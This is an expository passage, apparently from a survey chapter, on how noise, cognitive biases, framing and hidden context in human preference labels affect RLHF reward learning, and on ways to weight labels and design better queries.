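*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses repeated mistakes by giving every answer its own β. One of its examples is a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

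A language model acts as the judge. It reads the prompt, the two replies and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The answer's β is then

β = logistic(k · (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls. On the larger dataset the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, so an answer with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. An answer with a β near zero has almost no influence, so these settings come close to deleting every answer above the threshold.

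#### The simulated annotators

Horter and colleagues created synthetic training labels from two sets of test questions. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 questions on 30 biases, 29 of which they used. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. For each training question, they created three labels that marked the biased answer as preferred and one that marked the correct answer as preferred.

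With these labels, no fixed β can make the correct answer score higher. When the two answers have equal scores, each label pushes the difference in its own direction in proportion to its β, so if every β is the same, the three biased labels outweigh the correct one. The correct answer starts to gain only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. D values of 0.35 for the correct label and 0.45 for each biased label are enough, because they give β values of 0.82 and 0.18.

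The researchers trained a reward model on the labels and then trained the language model Mistral 7B to score well on it. The table shows how often the trained language model chose the correct answer on CogBias, in percent.

| Correct to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Before any of this training, Mistral scored 42.4%. A second model, Qwen3 8B, rose from 45.8% to 60.0% with the judge. On BRU, Mistral scored 49.2% with the judge and about 10% without it. However, guessing at random between two answers would also score about 50%, and the test had only 21 questions. Training on CogBias barely changed the score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

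The researchers counted the trained model's own choices, so these are gains in the policy. However, the baselines are weak. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using CogBias validation data and compared the result with fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and with random values. A fixed β mainly rescales the reward, and a random one contains no information about which labels are wrong. The comparison leaves out two obvious alternatives, deleting the suspect labels and training directly on the judge's choices.

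The first row of the table shows why the second rival matters. With one label for each answer, the simulated people provide no information about which answer is correct, so everything training adds must come from the judge. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs, and the trained model chose correctly 82.7% of the time.

#### Which part of the method helps

The judge can rate the situation, the answer, or both. Earlier work lowered β for difficult situations, using signals such as how long a person took. In a test on BRU, rating only the situation gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than the 9.9% with β fixed at 1. Rating only the chosen answer gave 54.6%, and using both gave 50.2%. It makes sense that rating only the situation didn't help, because all four labels on a question share the same situation, so lowering β for all of them also gives less weight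 to the label from the person who avoided the trap.

The method works only where the judge can recognise the bias. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points over the baseline. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. The researchers also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the resulting β values still favoured correct labels on balance at 57% accuracy. For this test, they recalculated β but did not train new models.

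### Correcting labels without modelling people

Other methods ask how likely a label is to be wrong, without saying why. The simplest assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed. *Robust DPO* uses this to correct the DPO loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label) − ε · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.1, the loss for the given label has a weight of 1.125 and the loss for the reversed label has a weight of −0.125. Averaged over the 90% of labels that are right and the 10% that are wrong, the reversed terms cancel and leave the loss that correct labels would have produced. At ε = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, so the average is still right, but the loss varies much more from label to label. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

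Random flips are as common on easy queries as on close calls, whereas someone with a low β makes more mistakes on close calls. Correcting for random flips therefore doesn't solve the taxi problem. If the designer assumes a flip rate of 5%, the inferred differences of 2 and 0.5 become about 2.5 and 0.56, which are even further apart.

Random flips at one rate are also fairly harmless because they leave the order of the options intact. If 20% of answers flip, a clip that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 74%, and one that should win 60% wins 56%. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy directly on such win rates, with no reward model and no model of the person. In simulated control tasks with flipped preferences, the policy learned about as well as methods with a reward model, which shows that a method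 can cope with noise without estimating it.

#### Finding the bad labels

Corrections that assume a single flip rate work less well as that rate grows. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and compared language models trained on the results. Robust DPO and cDPO, a related method that softens every label by the same amount, reduced the loss in performance, but it was still noticeable at the higher rates. Limiting how much conflicting or extreme pairs could change the model worked better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the probability of a flip vary between pairs.

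Software can also look for individual labels that fit badly with what it has learned. RIME, a method for simulated robots, trains on the labels that agree reasonably well with its current reward model and reverses those that disagree strongly. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates a flip probability for each label as it trains a language model. After the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, the average estimate was 0.47 for reversed labels and 0.20 for the rest. A reversed label got the higher estimate in about 73% of random pairings with an unmodified one, compared with 50% for guessing. Since unmodified labels outnumber reversed ones four to one, a filter this accurate would also remove many good labels.

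A model that starts correcting labels too soon may confirm its own errors. Training normally for the first 30% of the schedule before correcting labels, instead of the first 7%, raised the average score of *PLC-DPO* on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6, though it hardly changed how well the method detected flipped labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the underlying assumption explicit. It gives every comparison a weight w between 0 and 1:

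P(observed label) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the true preference agrees with the label. A weight w of 1 treats the label as correct, 0.5 gives it no influence, and 0 reverses it. With a free weight for every label, the model could fit any disagreement by setting w to 0. A penalty therefore discourages low weights, and the method relies on most labels being right.

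That assumption fails on Horter and colleagues' data, where three quarters of the labels favour the biased answer. A method that relies on the majority would probably learn the bias and treat the correct labels as errors. An outside judge can help because its judgement does not depend on how many people made the mistake, so it can overrule them.

### Whose preference the model learns

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks being paternalistic. They reply that the method intervenes only where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, and that a model trained on those errors would pass them on to its users.

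The reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, because probability theory settles which answer is right. It is weaker for most comparisons people make in practice. Someone who prefers the gentler of two responses about a diagnosis may have been misled by its framing, or may value gentleness. The choice is the same in both cases, so the judge would have to assume what the person ought to want.

Because β never falls below zero, the judge can give an answer no weight but cannot reverse it. This limits the judge's influence on a single comparison but offers little protection across a dataset, where ignoring three people out of four lets the fourth decide. The method succeeds in these experiments by doing this.

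The judge may also share the biases it is meant to detect, because language models learn many of them from people. Before calibration, the judge for CogBias scored some types of bias backwards. The researchers fixed this by reversing its scores for those types, using 20 examples per type with known answers. Ordinary preferences have no agreed set of correct answers to use for such a calibration.

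Designers can limit the judge's power by stating in advance what should not matter. FactorBT, an earlier method that Shejole and colleagues describe, takes a list of irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen, and estimates from the answers how strongly each feature influences each worker. The designer still decides what is irrelevant, but anyone can inspect the list and object to it. For subtler biases, researchers could explain the suspected error to the people who made the choice and ask them to choose again. If most of them keep their original answer, lowering that answer's β replaces their preference with the judge's.

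## Inconsistency that is not random

Developers rarely ask the same person the same preference question twice, so most datasets contain no direct measure of choice noise. Two studies from 2026 provide some evidence that people often contradict themselves, and that some of these contradictions have causes the logistic choice model leaves out, such as the wording of a question.

### Asking again after three days

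*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested whether people like chatbot replies that use personal information. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about their lives and one without. They could rate either reply much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

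| First preference | Preferred the same reply again | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% may not all be reversals, because someone who rated the replies about the same the second time would also count as disagreeing.

The logistic choice model predicts that people change their answers more often when two replies have similar scores. If a person picks reply A with probability p each time, independently, the chance that two answers match is p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to choosing the favoured reply 80% of the time. People choose the favoured reply 71% of the time when their preference is slight and 85% when it is strong, which with β = 1 means score differences of about 0.9 and 1.7. But with so few comparisons, the gap between slight and strong preferences could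 easily be due to chance.

The overall figure fits a very different explanation equally well, in which people always repeat their answer to 36% of the queries and effectively toss a coin on the rest.

| | 80% consistent on every query | 36% settled, 64% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer twice | 68% | 68% |
| Same answer three times | 52% | 52% |
| Two answers each way out of four | 15% | 24% |
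| Best possible accuracy in predicting an answer | 80% | 68% |

Asking every question four times can separate these explanations, given enough queries, but asking two or three times cannot. As the last row shows, the difference matters to developers because in the first case, but not the second, a reward model could predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this rate as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels. The rate is a true upper bound only if experts are unanimous or evenly split on each pair. If about 83% of experts favoured the same report in every pair, they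 would agree with one another just as often, but a model could predict 83% of their answers.

People may answer more consistently when the question is less a matter of taste. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, and later repeated some pairs in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is a fairly loose test, since one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

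### Scores for similar prompts

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, the chatbot ratings that Raj used. The other was PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, also from 0 to 100. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

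| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Share for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages are hard to reconcile. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) are inconsistent, which is much closer to the median annotator's rate.

The 15-point limit also makes a high rate likely. Ghafouri and colleagues chose that limit because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If those differences were normally distributed around zero, about 32% of them would exceed one standard deviation, regardless of how consistent people were.

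#### Were the questions the same?

Most of these pairs do not test whether someone scores the same reply the same way twice. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the person scored two different replies, and giving the better one a higher score is not inconsistent.

In 44 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these pairs because the scores were far apart, so the pairs cannot show how often people repeat a score. A short reply may also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation.

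The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts differed in how harmful they were in four of the seven pairs, which account for 392 of the 673 pairs of scores. In one of these four, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps.

The remaining three are tests of framing, because the researchers judged that only the wording differed. Across these three, 70.8% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

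| Subject of the two prompts | More than 30 points apart | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor. For the app, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so the second wording made many people more lenient. One person scored the first version 100 and the second 0.

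Even here, the question may not have stayed the same. The first reactor prompt refers to ignoring alarms, while the second refers to maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdowns. An engineer may see the same dangerous request in both, but a reader who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the second less alarming. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts, and the average score shifted significantly for one pair but not the other.

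#### Lenient and inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators were more lenient. They split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Here, however, they measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent. The researchers also simulated verdicts by panels of five, and two panels drawn from the same group will sometimes disagree on a close case. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward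 model.

### Errors that push in one direction

In the logistic choice model, the probability of choosing a clip depends only on the two clips' scores, so the clip's position on the screen and the wording of the question cannot affect it.

Suppose a person favours whichever clip is on the left, as if its score were 1 higher. With β = 1 and a true difference of 1, they choose the better clip 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. If software places the clips at random, they choose the better one 69% of the time overall, so they look to the learner like an unbiased person with a β of 0.8. But if the better clip is always on the left, the learner infers a difference of 2, and if it is always on the right, the learner infers no difference.

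Randomising positions does not correct for recency, the tendency to give more weight to the end of a clip. One of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between that reward and the end of the clip. In a ten-step clip, a reward of 1 at the first step counts as 0.39, so this teacher prefers a clip that earns 0.5 at the last step, even though it earns half as much. The teacher makes the same mistake every time, so its test-retest agreement is perfect and its estimated β is very high. A learner that gives more weight to consistent people will therefore give the most weight to this teacher.

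Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of describing the same outcome as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. Preferences can also depend on how people express them. In other research the paper cites, people chose one option over another but valued the rejected option more highly when rating the two separately. A single score for each option, plus unbiased noise, cannot explain both responses.

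### Disagreement that looks like noise

Pooling answers from different people can make steady preferences look like random errors. Suppose 73% of taxi passengers always prefer a fast ride to a gentle one, and 27% always prefer the gentle one. A learner that pools their answers with β = 1 infers that the fast ride is better by 1, just as it would for a single person who picks the fast ride 73% of the time. The two cases produce different data only if people answer the same question more than once. Each passenger would give the same answer twice, whereas the single person would do so only 61% of the time.

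*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this problem hidden context. Something that affects people's answers, here the kind of passenger, is missing from the learner's data.

With three options, hidden context can also change which one ranks first. Suppose each passenger's preferences never change, and 60% of passengers prefer fast driving to medium and medium to slow. The other 40% feel sick at high speed, so they prefer medium to slow and slow to fast.

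| Comparison | Share preferring the first option | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or medium | 60% | 42% |
| Fast or slow | 60% | 78% |
| Medium or slow | 100% | 82% |

If the designer collects the same number of answers about each pair, the logistic model ranks each option by the sum of its win rates against the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Fast driving scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, medium scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and slow scores 0.4. The learned reward therefore favours medium driving, even though 60% of passengers prefer fast.

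Medium speed may be a sensible compromise, but the designer did not choose to make one. If the designer had left slow driving out of the comparisons, the same passengers would have produced a reward that favours fast driving. The answers also don't record how sick the 40% feel, which most people would want to know before choosing a speed for everyone.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both would pass a test-retest check. Clearer instructions would resolve their disagreement if it comes only from reading the word differently, but would not help with the passengers, who understand the question and want different things.

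### What a wrong model of people costs

Researchers first studied how these errors harm learning mainly with simulated human teachers, because they could then compare what the software learned with the true reward. *B-Pref* used simulated teachers in 2021 for two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. It tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, changing one trait of the teacher at a time.

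Both methods did fairly well when the teacher gave only correct labels, even if the teacher skipped some queries or declared ties. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, they did better with a teacher who skipped queries or declared ties than with one who answered every query perfectly. They often did poorly when the teacher reversed 10% of the answers or followed the logistic choice model with β = 1.

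Both methods assumed that people choose in exactly this way, so the last result was not caused by a wrong model. Noisy answers contain less information than perfect ones about which clip is better, so the software learns less from the same number of queries. *B-Pref* thus established that noise can hurt these methods, but did not measure how much a better model of the noise would help. Later methods such as RIME do better with reversed labels, but researchers still test many of them on labels that software flipped at random, which do not lean in a consistent direction as recency and framing effects do.

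#### Known and unknown biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much it helps a learner to model human flaws correctly. They simulated people demonstrating a task, each with one of eight flaws, such as short-sightedness, optimism or random error. In small random environments, seven of the eight flaws could make a demonstration more informative than a perfectly rational one, provided the flaw had the right strength and the learner knew exactly what it was.

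In a driving simulation, drivers who planned less far ahead revealed more about their rewards. The learner had to infer which of four rewards a driver was pursuing while merging into traffic. Its remaining uncertainty was measured by log loss, which is log 4, or 1.386, when all four rewards seem equally likely. After the learner observed a driver with a planning horizon of seven steps, the loss was still 1.383, because this driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. With a horizon of three steps, the loss fell to 0.690, about what it would be if only two rewards remained and were equally likely. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed were easy to identify because they left the road to overtake.

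This resembles the earlier result that a learner can infer the size of a reward difference from logistic mistakes. Both results depend on the learner having the right model. When the learner treated biased people as noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the small reward is worth almost as much to them as the larger one.

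In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random error. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none.

#### Small errors in the model

A designer will never have an exact model of people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They too studied demonstrations, and they measured the model's error by the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act.

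Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof uses an artificial person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. Those actions take up so little of the possible range that the overall divergence stays tiny.

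The second theorem rules out such people. It requires the logarithm of the probability of each action to be a smooth, single-peaked function of the reward, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Improving the model enough to halve the divergence also halves this limit.

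The strength of the guarantee depends on c. For a preference query with β = 1 and one unknown score difference, the curvature is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable. If the difference may be as large as 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If it may be as large as 5, the multiplier is about 300, so a small divergence no longer guarantees a small error.

Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on human behaviour. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true model of human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the learned reward shrank steadily. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the test was much simpler than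 learning what people want from a chatbot.

The two papers are compatible, because treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted is a large error in the model, and the guarantee of Hong and colleagues then allows a large error in the reward. Ghosal and colleagues later found, similarly, that a fitted β made up for some biases but not for optimism. Marklund and Van Roy's analysis gives a reason to be more cautious with preference queries, because if people judge by regret, a learner that overlooks their false beliefs can go wrong even with unlimited answers.

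### Whether there is a stable preference to recover

All these models assume that a person has a preference and reports it imperfectly. On this view, more answers and a better account of the errors should give a more accurate estimate of the preference. The main evidence for this view is that averages are often very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human answers into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.975 with labelled adverts and 0.966 with unlabelled ones, where 1 is perfect.

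An average can be stable even when individuals are inconsistent or biased. If every passenger chose at random, with a 73% chance of picking the fast ride, two large halves of the data would still agree closely. They would also agree if a misleading question had pushed everyone in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue instead that some answers don't reflect any preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, someone may rate a chatbot's neutral reply about a controversial celebrity highly if they think of balance, and poorly if they think of evasiveness.

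Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM retests on this basis. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. All 18 cases about greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. But they called a case a non-attitude partly because they could think of no reason to have a preference about its content, which largely guaranteed this result. They also concede that they cannot observe what people were thinking; a person who carelessly moved the slider would leave the same record as a person with no opinion.

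They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. This makes it less likely that carelessness explains all the inconsistencies, though someone can pass a check and still rush through a greeting.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad reply, reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. Having no preference is also not a serious problem in itself for the logistic choice model, because if people without an opinion choose at random, the model gives both replies the same score, as it would for people who like them equally.

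A preference that changes with the wording is a harder case. Suppose 70% of people choose reply A under one wording and 30% under another. The designer can add a term for the wording, just as they could for a bias towards the left. With β = 1, these percentages correspond to score differences of 0.85 and −0.85. Perhaps people are indifferent, and the first wording pushes them by 0.85 towards A and the second by 0.85 towards B. Or perhaps they prefer A by 0.85, the first wording is neutral, and the second pushes them by 1.7 towards B. Both explanations fit the answers exactly, and collecting more answers under the same two wordings cannot show which is right.

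For a bias towards the left, the designer can swap the clips and take the average, because neither side of the screen deserves an advantage. Different wordings are not interchangeable in this way, so someone has to decide which one best brings out what people want. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but evidence from outside the dataset could support it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference should predict what people do, so researchers could check which wording produces answers that better predict the reply people later choose for their own use. If neither set of answers predicts that choice, they give little reason to believe that people had a stable preference between the two replies.

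## Designing queries around human noise

Designers usually choose which clips people compare, and a model of human error can help them choose. If people waver between similar clips, clearly different ones will get more reliable answers. But an easy question is useless if the designer already knows what the person will choose.

### How much an answer can teach

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that someone gives 95.3% of the time has an entropy of 0.28. The information gain of a query is

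H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

The first term is the designer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the designer knew the reward, and it comes entirely from choice noise.

Suppose each extra minute in a taxi lowers a passenger's utility by 1, and the designer thinks a hard brake is equally likely to lower it by 1 or 7. With β = 1, four possible queries compare as follows.

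| Trip A, compared with trip B | Chooses A if a brake costs 1 | Chooses A if a brake costs 7 | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second shorter | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Three minutes shorter | 95% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Two minutes shorter, one hard brake | 73% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Four minutes shorter, one hard brake | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

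The answer to the near-tie in the first row is very uncertain, but the designer learns nothing from it because the passenger would waver equally however much they dislike braking. The second query is easy to answer but also uninformative. The last query is the best because the passenger would answer confidently either way, and the designer does not know which answer to expect.

This ranking depends on the assumed β. If the passenger never made mistakes, the last two queries would each remove all the uncertainty and provide 1 bit. For a passenger with β = 0.1, the last query provides only 0.02 bits. Getting back to 0.72 bits would take a more extreme comparison, such as ten hard brakes against a 40-minute delay.

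### Asking easier questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compare information gain with volume removal, an older rule that picks queries to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. Volume removal scores a query only by how evenly the predicted answers are split, so it rates the near-tie in the table almost as highly as the four-minute query and gives its highest possible score to two identical clips. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has only a range for the right speed, 0 to 10 metres per second, and asks whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1.

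They tested both rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 random reward functions. With information gain, the software learned faster on every task and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Their answers followed the logistic choice model that the software assumed, which favours a method built on that model.

The user study is therefore more informative. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a real Fetch robot arm. Each person first ranked a list of features by importance, then answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each query. On a seven-point scale, people rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). For driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs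 that they could not tell apart.

At the end, people compared the behaviour learned from each set of answers, again only for driving and tossing, and significantly preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05). This is direct evidence that choosing better queries can improve a policy in people's judgement. However, the study did not include random queries, and in the simulations information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries did.

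#### When to stop asking

Answering takes time, so Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each query's information gain. They prove that the software should stop asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining query.

In the taxi example, the four-minute query initially provides 0.72 bits of information on average. If the passenger chooses A, an equivalent question provides 0.16 bits, and after a second A, only 0.01. If a question must provide at least 0.1 bits to justify asking it, the designer should stop after two matching answers. If the answers conflict, the designer is back at even odds and should continue. The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, so someone who repeats the same mistake would convince the designer just as quickly.

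### Asking only what affects behaviour

Information gain gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the designer is also unsure whether gravel roads bother the passenger, but the taxi will work in a city that has no gravel roads. A question about gravel could have an information gain of 0.72 bits even though the answer would make no difference to any trip.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, replace uncertainty about the reward with disagreement about its consequences. Their software draws pairs of rewards that fit the answers so far and measures how well each pair agrees, for example on how to rank a set of trips. It then picks the query whose answer should increase this agreement most:

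best query = the one that maximises the average of f(R, R′) after the answer

R and R′ are two rewards that still fit, and f measures their agreement. If the designer calculates f using trips in the city, rewards that differ only about gravel already agree perfectly, so the software doesn't need to ask about gravel. The trips used to calculate f can also come from a different setting than the queries. For instance, a designer might collect answers in a simulator but care about how a real robot behaves.

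Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and real language data. They report that it improved on the best existing method by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The rule still needs a model of how people answer, so a wrong β can make it choose poor queries.

Software can also choose the form of the question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose between formats such as approval, corrections and comparisons of two actions. The robot chooses based on how well it has learned from each format, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to reply. But the method assumes that every reply is accurate, so it could favour demonstrations from someone who finds the controls hard to use. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β helped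 most in that situation.

### Getting more from each answer

A plain choice between two clips doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one. With β = 1, people almost never choose the worse clip whether the reward gap is 5 or 10, so a designer needs hundreds of answers to tell these gaps apart.

#### Ties and strength ratings

Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" option and a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With β = 1,

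P(A) = logistic(score(A) − score(B) − δ)

P(B) = logistic(score(B) − score(A) − δ)

and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1 and a true gap of 1, the person picks the better clip 50% of the time, the worse one 12% and "About Equal" 38%. Without the extra option, they would pick the worse clip 27% of the time. The usual loss counts a tie as half a vote for each clip, whereas this model treats it as evidence that the gap is small compared with δ.

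In the simulations, the option reduced wrong answers for every query rule. It also improved volume removal, because two identical clips no longer received the highest score. The user study did not offer the option, so these results don't show how real people would use it.

With more thresholds, the same model can handle strength ratings. Suppose people say "slightly better" when they perceive a gap above 1 and "much better" when they perceive one above 3. If the true gap is 2, they would call the better clip "much better" 27% of the time and "slightly better" 46%, choose "About Equal" 22%, and prefer the worse clip 5%. But people use scales differently, and one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so the designer may have to estimate thresholds for each person, just as Raj fits a separate line to each person's ratings.

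#### Response times

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often explain this with a diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the running total reaches a for clip A or −a for clip B. The evidence drifts towards the better clip at a rate equal to the score gap. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a · gap))

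mean decision time = (a / gap) · tanh(a · gap)

The first formula is the logistic choice model with β = 2a. A more cautious person, with a higher a, is slower and more consistent. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so for large gaps the mean decision time is roughly a divided by the gap, and it keeps shrinking as the gap grows, even when the choice is already almost certain. If each choice of A counts as 1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the mean decision time equals gap / a.

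*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the relationship between response time and preference strength to estimate how much people value different options. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times sped up learning, and the extra information came mainly from queries where people had strong preferences.

This follows from the formulas. The table compares how many answers a designer needs to estimate a gap with a standard error of 1, assuming that β and δ are known and both equal 1, and that a toss-up takes 5 seconds.

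| True gap | Mean decision time | Choices only | With "About Equal" | With decision times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 s | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.8 s | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.0 s | 150 | 57 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 22,000 | 8,100 | 20 |

For close calls, timing adds little because the choices already vary. For a gap of 10, timing cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of about 1,000. This would solve much of the earlier problem with the risky prize, where almost perfectly consistent choices could not be used to work out how large the prize was.

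Real response times include more than deliberation. If pressing the key takes half a second and the designer doesn't subtract that time, a gap of 10 looks like a gap of less than 7. With video, people may also make up their minds before the clip ends, or hesitate because they missed something. Cautious people also respond more slowly, so a designer who pools people without estimating each person's *a* would mistake cautious people for indifferent ones.

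### Showing people what the program does now

Most query rules are designed to improve the reward model across all behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this wastes answers on behaviour the current policy no longer produces. For example, asking about clips in which a robot falls over does little to help once the robot can walk.

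Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) draws clips at random from the most recent recordings, usually the last ten. PEBBLE, which QPA builds on, draws from the last 100 and picks pairs on which three reward models disagree. QPA also takes half of the policy's training data from recent recordings and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label.

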